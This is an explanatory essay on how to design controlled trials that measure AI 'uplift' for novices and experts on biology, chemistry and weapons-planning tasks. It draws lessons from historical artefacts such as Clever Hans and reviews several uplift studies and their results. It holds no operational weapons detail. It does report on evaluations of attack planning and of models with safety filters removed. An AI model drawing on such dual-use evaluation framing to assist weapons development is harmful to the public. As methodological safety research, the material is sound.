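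*Science* had retracted the 2009 paper by then, but according to *Origin of XMRV and its Demise as a Human Pathogen*, the false positive had already led many patients to start taking antiretroviral drugs in the hope of a cure.

Contamination in an AI trial, where people in the control group use AI, usually makes the measured effect too small. The stray virus made the effect too large, so its closest equivalent is a difference in how researchers treat the two groups. Staff who show the AI group how to use the chatbot might also explain part of the task, or a stricter panel might grade the control group's plans. When a model takes a test alone, leaked questions can inflate its score. Some test designers put a unique string of characters into their files, and a model that can reproduce the string has probably seen them. The plasmid DNA was a sign of contamination in the same way, because it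 had no natural source.

Researchers could also copy the blinded comparison by sending coded plans from both groups to several panels. They could include some plans twice under different codes and add a few harmless plans with known strengths or errors. If a panel gave the same plan very different scores or missed the known errors, its comparison of the two groups would be unreliable. Repeating the whole trial is harder than retesting blood, because participants are no longer novices after the first trial. A repeat needs new people and often a newer model, and either might explain a different result.

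### Who was doing the typing?

Facilitated communication is a method for people who speak little or not at all, many of them autistic. A facilitator supports the person's hand, wrist or elbow while they point at letters or type. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, which defends the method, explains that the support was meant to steady the person's movements and prevent impulsive typing, and that facilitators would withdraw it as the person improved.

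With a facilitator supporting their hand, patients who had barely communicated before produced written messages. The results were convincing because it was plausible that the patients had the words but couldn't control the movement. The facilitator, who seemed to supply only physical support, also knew the question and usually the answer, and could guide the hand without realising it. The missing control was a question whose answer only the patient knew.

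Researchers created such questions by showing the two people different pictures, with neither able to see the other's. If the patient sees a key and the facilitator sees a cup, the typed word "key" must have come from the patient and "cup" from the facilitator. When both see a key, the word "key" doesn't show who supplied it, and ordinary sessions were always like this.

In tests of facilitated communication, the typed words tended to match what the facilitator had seen. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* (Faure, Legou and Gepner, 2021) reports that most, but not all, validation studies with control procedures failed to confirm that autistic participants were writing the messages.

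The method still has defenders. *Augmentative and alternative communication in autism spectrum disorder* quotes a claim that over 100 peer-reviewed articles support it. That number means little if many of the articles lack the same control. The paper itself describes a boy who communicates with a letter board held by his father. It relies on careful observation to rule out the father's influence, but observation also convinced people of the method in the first place. Other researchers have looked for the patient's contribution in measurements of movement, as Faure and colleagues did, or in writing style, as in *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text*. Such evidence could show that patients contribute something to the typing, but it shows who knows the answer less directly than the picture test does.

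The equivalent fault in an AI evaluation occurs when an expert tester's questions contain the answer. A novice baker might ask a chatbot, "Why didn't my bread rise?", while an expert might ask, "Was the water hot enough to kill the yeast?" If the chatbot agrees and elaborates, the transcript will contain a correct diagnosis that came from the expert.

The follow-up test in the 2023 hackathon has a similar problem. The researchers used their private list to ask Llama 2 for the items that participants had missed, so the test is good evidence that the model could produce the information, but weaker evidence that a novice would have known to ask for it.

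Evaluators could adapt the picture test. On a harmless task, they could give the tester one made-up number and the model a document containing a different one, then check which number ends up in the finished plan. It would take less work to read the chat logs and note whether each important fact first appears in the tester's messages or the model's.

Unlike facilitated communication, which is useful only if the patient is the author, an uplift evaluation deliberately measures what a person and a model achieve together. An excellent plan that an expert writes with a model's help is legitimate evidence about experts with models. It becomes misleading when evaluators credit the model alone or assume that a novice would have done as well.

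### The horse that could count

More than a century ago, a horse called Hans became famous for answering mathematical questions by tapping his hoof. People were convinced because his answers were right and nobody was deliberately signalling to him. The missing control was a questioner who didn't know the answer, or whom the horse couldn't see.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans under varied conditions. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* recounts his finding that the horse was reacting to tiny, unconscious movements of the questioner and the audience, such as a jerk of the head. People's posture and expression changed as the taps approached the right number, so Hans only had to keep tapping until he noticed the change. He couldn't do this when the questioner didn't know the right number.

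Animal researchers have known this story ever since, but Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains that too many papers still pass peer review without proper controls for such cues. He had just reviewed a study in which the same person set up the choices, presented them, watched the animal and recorded its response. Similarly, *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* warns that handlers of working dogs may walk faster past places where they expect no target and linger where they expect one.

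Experimenters can give these cues without meaning to, so careful researchers design experiments that prevent them. In *Vocal usage learning and vocal comprehension learning in harbor seals*, the experimenter listened to white noise over headphones until the seal had responded, so they didn't know which sound the seal had heard. In *Garrano Horses Perceive Letters of the Alphabet on a Touchscreen System*, researchers turned the screen away from the experimenter and had a computer choose where each letter appeared.

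An AI evaluator can give the same kind of cue by reacting to answers. For example, a tester who knows the right answer might write "Are you sure?" after every wrong one. On a question with four options, a model with no knowledge of the subject that never repeats a guess would be right 25% of the time on its first try, 50% within two tries, 75% within three and always within four. If the tester stops at the right answer and records a success, the model scores 100%. The questions may contain no hints, so checking them for leaked facts, as with the expert tester, would not reveal the problem.

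Evaluators can avoid cueing the model by scoring only its first answer, or by using a fixed script that challenges right and wrong answers equally often. Using a tester who doesn't know the answers also works, as it did with Clever Hans. A related problem, in which a model picks the right option from its wording alone, can occur without any tester.

A model that received cues may still have the knowledge being tested. Pfungst could conclude that Hans did not understand arithmetic because the horse failed when the cues were gone. An evaluator who finds cues in old transcripts has learned only that those transcripts are poor evidence, and has to rerun the test without the cues. This is much easier with a model than with a horse, because evaluators can give the same questions to fresh copies of the model as often as they like, and no copy remembers the previous session.

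### Negative controls as a general method

Each of these controls addressed a particular problem. In 2010 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and colleagues proposed negative controls as a general method for finding bias in observational studies, in which researchers compare people who happened to receive a treatment with people who didn't. The negative control can be an outcome that the treatment can't affect, or a different treatment that can't affect the outcome.

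*Long-term cardiovascular outcomes of COVID-19* used both kinds of negative control. The researchers checked whether COVID-19 was associated with conditions that nobody had reason to connect with it, such as excessive hair growth and a perforated eardrum. They also compared heart disease in people who had received a flu vaccine on odd-numbered and even-numbered days of the month, expecting no difference.

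A negative control is useful only if it can detect the bias researchers are worried about. *Nonsteroidal Anti‐Inflammatory Drugs and the Risk of Periodontitis Among Adults With Osteoarthritis* studied whether common painkillers affect gum disease, and used tooth decay as the control outcome. The drugs should not affect tooth decay, but people who look after their health may have less of it and may also use painkillers differently. An outcome unrelated to health habits would have shown no association with the drugs even if those habits were distorting the main result. *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper that builds on Lipsitch's framework, therefore advises researchers to define the source and expected direction of the bias in advance.

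Even well-chosen negative controls can mislead. *Negative controls*, a paper on their limits, points out that these controls can raise a false alarm, because a bias in the control comparison may not affect the main one. They can also miss a problem if two biases cancel out. Passing the check makes a result more credible but doesn't prove it.

Uplift trials usually assign people to groups at random, which removes much of the bias that worries epidemiologists, at least in large groups. Negative controls are still useful for problems that arise later, such as participants dropping out, unequal coaching and biased grading. Suppose graders give the AI group's plans 12 points more than the control group's. Both groups had also written a short introduction before anyone had access to the model, and graders give the AI group 9 points more for that as well. The model can't have caused the 9 points,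 so either the AI group was better from the start or the graders favoured it. Subtracting 9 from 12 gives an uplift of 3 points, but that is only correct if the bias is the same size in both parts of the task.

The table lists the artefacts in this section, with the controls that expose them and similar faults in AI evaluations.

| Type of artefact | Control that exposes it | AI counterpart | Possible check |
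|---|---|---|---|
| A real but unspecific effect, as with the clumping molecules | Repeat the experiment with detergent, or try an unrelated enzyme | Longer and tidier plans get higher scores whatever their content | Put all plans into the same format and grade them again |
| Stray material or unequal handling, as with XMRV | Send coded samples to several laboratories, with known positives and negatives | Staff coach or grade the two groups differently, or test questions have leaked | Send coded plans to several panels, and search for leaked questions |
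| A helper who supplies the answer, as in facilitated communication | Show the helper and the patient different pictures | An expert tester's questions contain the answer | Give the tester and the model different facts, or trace each fact through the chat logs |
| Cues from the questioner's reactions, as with Clever Hans | Use a questioner who doesn't know the answer | The tester keeps prompting until the model is right | Use a fixed script and score the first answer |
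| Groups that differ for other reasons, as in observational studies | Measure an outcome that the treatment can't affect | The AI group is more skilled, or graders favour it | Compare the groups on work done before anyone had the model |

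## What must the control group and the AI group have in common?

The difference between two groups' results measures the effect of a model only if access to the model is the only difference between the groups. If the AI group also has more time, better coaching or more talent, those advantages raise its success rate too, and p1 − p0 includes their effect as well as the model's.

Active Site's 2025 trial shows how much work it takes to keep two groups alike. The 153 novices worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 76 controls and the 77 people in the AI group could all use the internet, and the AI group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

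| What has to match | How a mismatch would pass for uplift | What Active Site did |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | The control group has only textbooks, so a video that anyone could find online counts as help from the model. | Gave both groups search engines, YouTube, scientific databases and read-only access to forums |
| Time | The AI group works longer, or goes on studying at home. | Held the same number of sessions for both groups and banned study outside them |
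| Equipment | The AI group has better instruments, or the controls have to queue for theirs. | Gave both groups a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials to choose from |
| Training | Only the AI group attends a course on using AI, and the course also teaches some biology. | Gave everyone the same four-hour AI course before assigning the groups |
| Pay | Only the AI group can earn a bonus, so it tries harder. | Paid everyone by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol |
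| Instructions | The AI group gets a list of steps and the control group only a goal. | Told everyone the goal of each task and nothing about the method |
| Prior skill | More people in the AI group have worked in a laboratory before. | Excluded anyone with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques, then assigned people at random |

Equal internet access mattered because both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. If Active Site had given internet access only to the AI group, anything that group learned from YouTube would have looked like uplift from AI.

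The timing of the training also mattered. If only the AI group had taken the course, it would have had four extra hours of preparation, including exercises in situations close to biology. Because everyone took the course before the draw, nobody could pay less attention knowing they would not need it. The drawback is that Active Site taught 76 people to use a tool and then asked them not to use it for eight weeks.

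A trial can match its two groups and still be unrealistic. Active Site blocked email, messaging and posting on forums for both groups, and one critic objected that a real attacker would use all three. The restrictions favour neither group, but they narrow the question to what AI adds for someone who can't ask another person for help. The critic suggested giving both groups every realistic tool and withholding only the model from the controls. This would be closer to real life, but strangers on a forum might send the controls text from a chatbot, which no firewall could stop.

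The AI group's models also changed during the trial. The group got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end, so the results reflect a mixture of models. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the groups, but it makes the trial harder to repeat. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about the difficulties of such studies. The solutions the paper documents include shared libraries of standard tasks and testing systems that track versions.

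### Prior skill and the luck of the draw

Researchers can give every participant the same laptop, but participants will still differ in talent. Random assignment ensures that only chance determines which group the more talented people join. In Active Site's study, an independent statistician randomized participants separately for the morning and afternoon sessions, and the staff could not see the assignment list.

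Chance can produce unequal groups even in a trial as large as Active Site's, where 15 people in the AI group had a bachelor's or master's degree, compared with 7 in the control group. Across all levels of education, chance would often produce a difference at least as large as the one between these groups (p = 0.256). But an imbalance matters if the characteristic affects success, even if the imbalance is not statistically significant.

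Hong and colleagues' data suggest which characteristics affected success in cell culture, the task with the most successes outside the warm-up exercise. Prior biology experience made almost no difference (an odds ratio of 1.02 for each standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary), but nonverbal reasoning made a large one (1.91). The AI group averaged 114.4 on the reasoning test and the control group 115.5, so the draw slightly favoured the controls, if anything. Only 127 people took the test, at the end of the trial. Still, these figures make it unlikely that the AI group did better at cell culture because its members were cleverer.

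### What the trial found

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were cell culture, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Participants also measured small volumes of liquid as a warm-up and RNA as a final task. The percentages for single tasks are from Active Site's summary, and the risk ratios are from Hong and colleagues.

| Outcome | AI group | Control group | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
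|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome. Only nine people in the whole trial completed all three tasks, and Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could change such a result. The confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it, so the trial had little power to detect a moderate effect.

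Cell culture provides the best evidence of a benefit. The AI group succeeded more often, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), even in a one-sided test for an advantage from AI. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02), and its successful participants typically needed three attempts, compared with four in the control group.

To see how far the others got, Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them, the exception being the final step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17.) This count overstates the evidence because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so if more people in the AI group start a task, that early lead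 can show up at every later step. A statistical model that treats each person's furthest step as a single result gives weaker evidence, putting the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96% for each task.

The chat logs suggest why the AI group got further without finishing more often. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models, but for molecular cloning the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group sent in its first request for materials sooner than the control group, but the two groups arrived at a correct request at similar rates. The AI group seems to have noticed the models' limits, because its belief that AI was helping declined between the second and eighth weeks. Over the same weeks, the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

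Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one model, which allows for differences between tasks and between people. For a typical task of this kind, they estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the model's assumptions hold. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it assumes that the tasks are similar enough to inform one another. The analysis reasonably summarizes a modest, uncertain benefit, but it is weaker evidence than a result from the outcome they had registered in advance.

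### Groups that grow apart during a trial

Groups that are alike at the start can become different if frustrated participants drop out of one group but stay in the other. In Active Site's trial, 13 people in the AI group and 12 in the control group left early or missed too many sessions, so attendance was almost identical. Among the 64 people in each group who attended regularly, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the control group succeeded at cell culture, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025).

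The analysis of all 153 people who started, with a p-value of 0.059, is safer than this one, which covers the people who actually took part. Random assignment balanced the groups at the start, but attendance may depend on how well the work is going. If early success with AI encourages certain people to keep coming, the regular attenders in the AI group will be different kinds of people from the regular attenders in the control group.

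Tasks that depend on each other cause a similar problem. Fourteen people in the AI group and nine in the control group produced the virus. But participants first had to succeed at cell culture, which 53 people in the AI group and 42 in the control group had done. Among those people, the success rates for virus production were 26% and 21%, so part of the AI group's lead came from having more people who could attempt the task. These two rates aren't a fair comparison either, because the models may have helped some weaker participants succeed at cell culture, and those participants would then have lowered the AI group's success rate for virus production.

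In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recommend dividing the work into independent segments, so that a participant who fails one can still attempt the next. Researchers could then compare the full groups on each segment, though they would have to supply whatever a participant had failed to make.

Their own study was a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet. They had two attempts at a three-day task to make harmless bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. On the first attempt, three people in the AI group and one in the control group completed all three days. After two attempts, the totals were four in the AI group and three in the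 control group, and laboratory analysis confirmed the product for three and two of them, respectively. With groups this small, chance alone would give the AI group a lead at least as large as its lead on the first attempt about a quarter of the time.

The Los Alamos staff also helped participants who were stuck, for instance by working with them on a further prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. In effect, the study compared people who had AI and an expert with people who had the internet and an expert. Helping the controls narrows the gap between the groups, while improving the AI group's prompts widens it, so the direction of the distortion is unknown. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the help probably made the task look easier than it was, and they advise future researchers to set a clear standard for when observers may step in.

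### When the control group uses AI

Contamination, the use of AI by the control group, has become hard to prevent. Many search engines display an AI-written summary above the results, so a participant looking up a term may get help from a language model without asking for it. Active Site used firewalls on the devices and the network to block these summaries and the websites of AI companies, but no firewall can reliably filter out ordinary web pages written with a chatbot.

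Researchers have even less control over what people do after hours. Active Site's participants went home every day for eight weeks, and they usually had their own computers and phones there. Control participants could also get tips from people in the AI group, although the two groups worked in separate rooms.

When control participants finished the trial or left it early, Active Site asked them whether they had used an AI tool during the study.

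| Answer | Control participants |
|---|---|
| Never | 65 |
| Once | 2 |
| Occasionally, in up to a quarter of sessions | 2 |
| More often | 0 |
| No answer available | 7 |

Contamination usually shrinks the measured effect. Suppose a share c of the control group uses AI and benefits as much as the AI group does. If the true success rates are p0 without AI and p1 with it, the control group's success rate is (1 − c) × p0 + c × p1, and the measured difference shrinks from p1 − p0 to (1 − c) × (p1 − p0). For example, if p0 is 10%, p1 is 25%, and 20 of 100 control participants cheat, the control group's rate rises to 13% and the measured uplift falls from 15 percentage points to 12.

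In Active Site's trial, four people in the control group, or 5%, admitted using AI. If they had benefited as much as the AI group did, the measured lead of 13.6 points in cell culture would mean a true lead of 14.3 points. Including the seven people without an answer would raise it to 15.9. The real number of people who used AI may have been higher, since people who broke the rule had a reason to deny it. But for AI use in the control group to have hidden half of the effect, half of that group would have had to use AI as productively as the AI group did. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that 65 people denied using it, even if some of them lied.

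Contamination shrinks the difference between the groups, so if the AI group still does better, the true benefit is probably larger than the measured one. If the groups do equally well, contamination is one possible reason, and the researchers need evidence that there was little of it. Contamination can't explain why Active Site's AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, because it doesn't reverse the direction of a difference.

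Removing the contaminated participants from the analysis only partly solves the problem. The people who turn to a chatbot at home may be the most ambitious or most desperate members of the control group, and without them the controls no longer match the AI group. Hong and colleagues sensibly kept the four in their main analysis and checked that leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

Rule-breaking by the AI group would have the opposite effect. Active Site banned home study for everyone, but the published survey on AI use covers only the control group. If people in the AI group had spent their evenings asking a chatbot about the next day's work, they would have had more time as well as more help, and the benefit of both would have shown up as uplift. Surveying both groups about their hours of study outside the sessions would help detect this.

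### Testing the same people twice

Researchers can avoid some of these problems with a crossover design, which tests each person both with and without the model. Each participant serves as their own control, so talent, education and experience are the same in both conditions.

The main advantage of testing each person both with and without AI is precision. Differences between people can easily obscure a model's effect, as they did in RAND's 2024 study, but they cancel out when researchers subtract each person's score without AI from their score with it. If ρ is the correlation between a person's two scores, and scores vary equally with and without AI, then testing N × (1 − ρ) / 2 people twice gives the same precision as testing N people once, half of them with AI. With a correlation of 0.8, testing 20 people twice is as precise as testing 200 people once.

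The disadvantage is that the first session affects performance in the second. Practice improves the second score whether or not AI is available. Participants who had AI in the first session may also remember what they learned from it, and this carry-over helps them in the session without it.

In an invented example, people score 30 points if their first session is without AI. Using AI adds 10 points, practice adds 6 points to any second session, and carry-over adds 4 points to a second session without AI if the first was with AI.

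| Order of sessions | First session | Second session | Score with AI minus score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, then with AI | 30 | 46 | 16 |
| With AI, then without AI | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Average of both orders | – | – | 8 |

If everyone works without AI first, the study reports an uplift of 16 points when the true uplift is 10. If half the participants follow each order, the practice effect cancels out and the average is 8, which is closer but too low by half of the carry-over. Comparing only the first sessions gives the correct 10 points but loses the extra precision that was the reason for testing people twice.

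In medicine, a washout period, in which patients wait for a drug to leave the body, can solve the problem. People don't forget a laboratory technique in two weeks, so researchers who study skills have to use two different tasks of similar difficulty. Even then, some general knowledge will carry over.

### Amazon's missing group

Amazon's 2026 study of attack planning combined both approaches. Gupta and colleagues divided the participants in each of the four domains into three groups, most with 42 to 49 people. They limited the range of prior knowledge. For the chemical scenario, for example, they required at least one college chemistry course and excluded people who had completed a degree in the subject. They also tried to spread experience with language models evenly across the groups. The last row of the table shows a fourth group that the study did not have.

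| Group | Day one (six hours) | Day two (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Write a plan with a search engine | Revise the plan with the model |
| Control only | Write a plan with a search engine | – |
| AI only | Write a plan with the model | – |
| Missing group | Write a plan with a search engine | Revise the plan with a search engine |

Gupta and colleagues measured "generative" uplift by comparing the AI-only group's plans with the other two groups' day-one plans. This comparison is fair because everyone had six hours and started from nothing. They measured "revisionist" uplift by comparing the crossover group's revised plans with the same people's plans from the day before. When revising, these people had the model, but they also had four more hours and a fresh look after a break. Nobody spent a second day without the model, so the data can't separate the effect of AI from the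 effects of the extra time and the break. The paper's discussion of limitations doesn't mention this.

Putting the model second made sense, because people who have seen its answers can't later work as if they hadn't. Amazon could have kept this order and added a fourth group by inviting the control-only participants back for a second day to revise their plans with only a search engine. Suppose that group's average score rose from 30 to 38, while the crossover group's rose from 30 to 42. The second day alone would then account for 8 points of the crossover group's gain, and the model for the other 4.

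The study's decision rule reduces the effect of extra time because it requires both the day-one plans and the revised plans to improve on the same measure. Extra time can inflate the revised plans' scores, but it can't affect the day-one comparison because both groups had six hours. A model that gave no help would therefore be unlikely to satisfy the rule.

The rule still has two weaknesses. If the model helps people write plans from scratch, the extra time alone may satisfy the other half of the rule, in which case that half adds little independent confirmation. The rule could also miss a real hazard, such as a model that is very useful at the start of the work but helps little once someone has a plan.

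Radiology was the only domain that met the rule, and its clearest gains were in the technical quality of plans written from scratch. In chemistry, technical quality didn't improve, but the revised plans were better on operational matters such as avoiding the police. There was no material uplift in biology or the nuclear scenario. Experts judged the model's instruction to be expert-level in 19% of the biology cases and 26% of the nuclear ones, well below the figures for chemistry and radiology.

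Figures in the paper's appendix give some indication of how much the extra time mattered. Technical and operational experts separately estimated the chance that each plan would get as far as delivering the weapon or, in the nuclear scenario, the material. The figures cover only plans written or revised with the model, so both columns for each type of expert are for AI-assisted plans.

| Domain | Technical experts, plans from scratch | Technical experts, revised plans | Operational experts, plans from scratch | Operational experts, revised plans |
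|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 12% | 11% | 17% | 28% |
| Biology | 7% | 7% | 21% | 29% |
| Radiology | 28% | 17% | 21% | 28% |
| Nuclear | 8% | 9% | 14% | 14% |

In three of the four domains, the operational experts' estimates were 7 to 11 points higher for the revised plans than for the plans written from scratch. Access to the model can't explain the difference, because both groups had it. The extra time is the obvious candidate, and it would also explain why chemistry's gain appeared only in revised plans and only on the operational side. But different people produced the two kinds of plan, and the model may be better at criticising a plan than at writing one. The missing group would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

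The technical estimates for radiology show the opposite pattern. People who had the model from the start did much better than those who used it to revise, even though the revisers had worked for ten hours in total. The revisers may have been reluctant to abandon plans they had already written. Extra time can't explain the high scores of people who worked for only one day, so those scores make Amazon's radiology finding more credible than the revised plans alone would.

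### Experts as their own controls

The case for testing each person both with and without AI is strongest for experts, because they differ from one another much more than novices do. A researcher three years past a doctorate and a professor with twenty years of experience in virology are both experts, but their results would differ greatly whether or not they used AI. The critic who objected to Active Site's ban on email also proposed an experiment in which each expert does one task with only the internet and another of similar difficulty with both the internet and AI. Half the experts would start with AI and half without, and the researchers would group them by degree and years of experience.

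The critic favoured studying experts because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so a model should become useful to them before it becomes useful to novices. Uplift among experts would then be an early warning. Another commentator replied that novices are far more numerous. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a large scale, the United States would have about 300 such people, but on average only 0.2 of them would be among the roughly 200,000 people with biology doctorates. This reply is about how many people could pose a danger, whereas the critic's argument is about when the danger appears.

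The same commentator doubted that a crossover was necessary, because randomly assigning around 100 experts might balance the groups well enough. It might, but recruiting 100 specialists for weeks of laboratory work would be very expensive. If experts' scores on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.8, a crossover that tested ten experts twice would provide the same precision.

Experts should also gain less from practice than novices, because they have used most of the techniques for years. It is harder to find two tasks that are equally difficult for people with different specialities. A shared library of standard tasks, one of the solutions Paskov and colleagues describe, would help if it recorded how hard people find each task. Researchers could also have half of the experts do each task with AI and the other half do it without, so that an easier task would favour neither condition.

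Many scientists now use AI in their daily work. In the session without it, they may perform worse than they did before they adopted it, because they have lost a familiar tool. This would inflate the measured uplift. Researchers could reduce this bias by recruiting experts who rarely use AI and training them to use it beforehand, or by giving all participants time to get used to working without it.

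## What can people already do without AI?

Researchers who have matched their two groups must also decide what the control group may use instead of the model. That choice affects the base rate, and therefore the measured uplift.

### Five baselines for one result

In a hypothetical study, 100 novices with an AI model and the internet try to work out why a harmless experiment failed, and 45 succeed. The researchers also test five groups of 100 people without AI.

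| Group without AI | Success rate | Difference from novices with AI (45%) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices who guess | 5% | +40 percentage points | 9 |
| Novices with a search engine | 20% | +25 | 2.25 |
| Novices with a set of well-chosen papers and videos | 30% | +15 | 1.5 |
| Novices with a human tutor | 50% | −5 | 0.9 |
| Trained experts with a search engine | 60% | −15 | 0.75 |

A newspaper could truthfully report that AI makes novices nine times as likely to succeed, or that they would do better with a tutor.

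Comparing a model with guessing is a useful check on the test itself, but it counts everything people could have found with a search engine as the model's contribution. Most uplift trials therefore give the control group the internet. Anthropic's reason for this choice is that the usefulness of AI should be compared with "the most easily accessible alternative". Giving participants the papers and videos makes for a stronger baseline, because the researchers have already done the searching.

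The tutor row needs more careful interpretation, because someone planning an attack can rarely hire a tutor, who might ask awkward questions or call the police. A model that teaches slightly worse than a person could still add a lot of risk if anyone can use it in private. The expert row shows how close the novices have come to expert performance, but it doesn't measure uplift, because experts and novices aren't comparable groups.

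In some evaluations, experts have to imagine what people could do without the model. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic had more than a dozen specialists question the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 3 meant help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 meant insights that few experts in the world could provide. The median was 2, which meant specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. The scale ranks several baselines, but each rating depends on the expert's guess about what a search or a colleague would have produced.

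### Novices with AI and novices with a search engine

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten, with backgrounds such as English literature, film and psychology, answered questions from six of the sets over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Each usually did one longer coding or design task, either with or without AI.

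People in the AI condition could choose from several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. People in the control condition could search the internet but had to use a search page without AI summaries.

Overall accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI. People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks people to find faults in laboratory work, scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. On a similar test about human pathogens, they rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, and on one of the coding tasks, from 16.7% to 77.8%. On another coding task, everyone scored zero in both conditions, so it can't show whether AI helped.

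The very low base rates partly reflect the scoring. On the VCT and similar tests, a person sees a list of four to ten statements and must pick all the true ones and none of the false ones. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right 6% of the time and a ten-statement question right 0.1% of the time. The control group's 5.1% lies within that range, so a search engine may have helped these novices very little.

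SecureBio also designed the VCT that way. Its questions are meant to have no answer on the internet, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. Such questions keep the base rate low and so allow a large ratio. The choice is defensible, because if a lack of knowledge really does hold attackers back, they probably lack the knowledge they can't look up. But a project also includes many steps that anyone can look up, so a fourfold improvement on the hardest questions doesn't mean a fourfold improvement in the whole project. The benefit was far smaller in Active Site's laboratory trial, which used models from the same year.

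An internet baseline can be too high if participants can find the test online. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found the full text of questions from two of the public test sets online. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one set. For the other, which had only a few questions online, they asked participants not to look at the answers.

### How good is the expert baseline?

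Zhang and colleagues also had expert scores for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The novices scored 27.7% to the experts' 22.2% on the VCT, and 41.3% to 31.0% on the human-pathogen test. The experts scored higher on a molecular biology test, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

The experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues, and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Novices had up to an hour and a half on these kinds of test, or three to six times as long. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of AI with the effect of extra time, which favours the novices.

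Extra time can't be the whole explanation, because the novices without AI also had an hour and a half and scored only 5.1% on the VCT. Their scores barely changed as they worked. But experts know what to look for and might have made much better use of another hour. The study recorded each novice's best guess every 30 minutes, so a fairer comparison could use the guess after the first half-hour, which is closest to the experts' time limit. On the human-pathogen test, scores with AI rose as people kept working, so the novices' lead over the experts would probably be smaller after 30 minutes.

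The samples were also small, with 60 VCT questions and about two participants per question. If half of those answers came from people with AI, their score of 27.7% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The score is therefore clearly higher than the control group's 5.1%, but not clearly higher than the experts' 22.2%. "About as good as experts who had less time" is a safer description than "better than experts".

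The VCT's expert score has become a standard point of comparison. Ho and Berg quote the test's developers as reporting that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic uses that score as a threshold for its models, and it called the test saturated because even its older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed the threshold by May 2025. Ho and Berg think calling it saturated was probably a mistake, because the best score by any model at the time was only 43.8%. The threshold no longer distinguished between models, but their scores still could. A year later, Anthropic reported 47% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 56% for Claude Mythos 5.

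A score of 22% is also a poor measure of how good experts are at their jobs. The experts worked alone for half an hour on unusually hard questions with strict marking, whereas a virologist whose experiment has failed can ask a colleague, read for a day, or run the experiment again. A model that beats the baseline knows things many virologists can't recall or find quickly. That is worrying, but it doesn't mean the model can replace a virologist.

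Expert baselines can also favour the humans by giving them more resources. Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics compare models with 57 skilled people on a task that involves designing RNA sequences. The people had two to three hours, while the models had two hours of computing time and a limit of one million tokens (the units of text that models read and write). *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis, estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, measured by cost. It recommends showing how the model's score changes as its budget grows.

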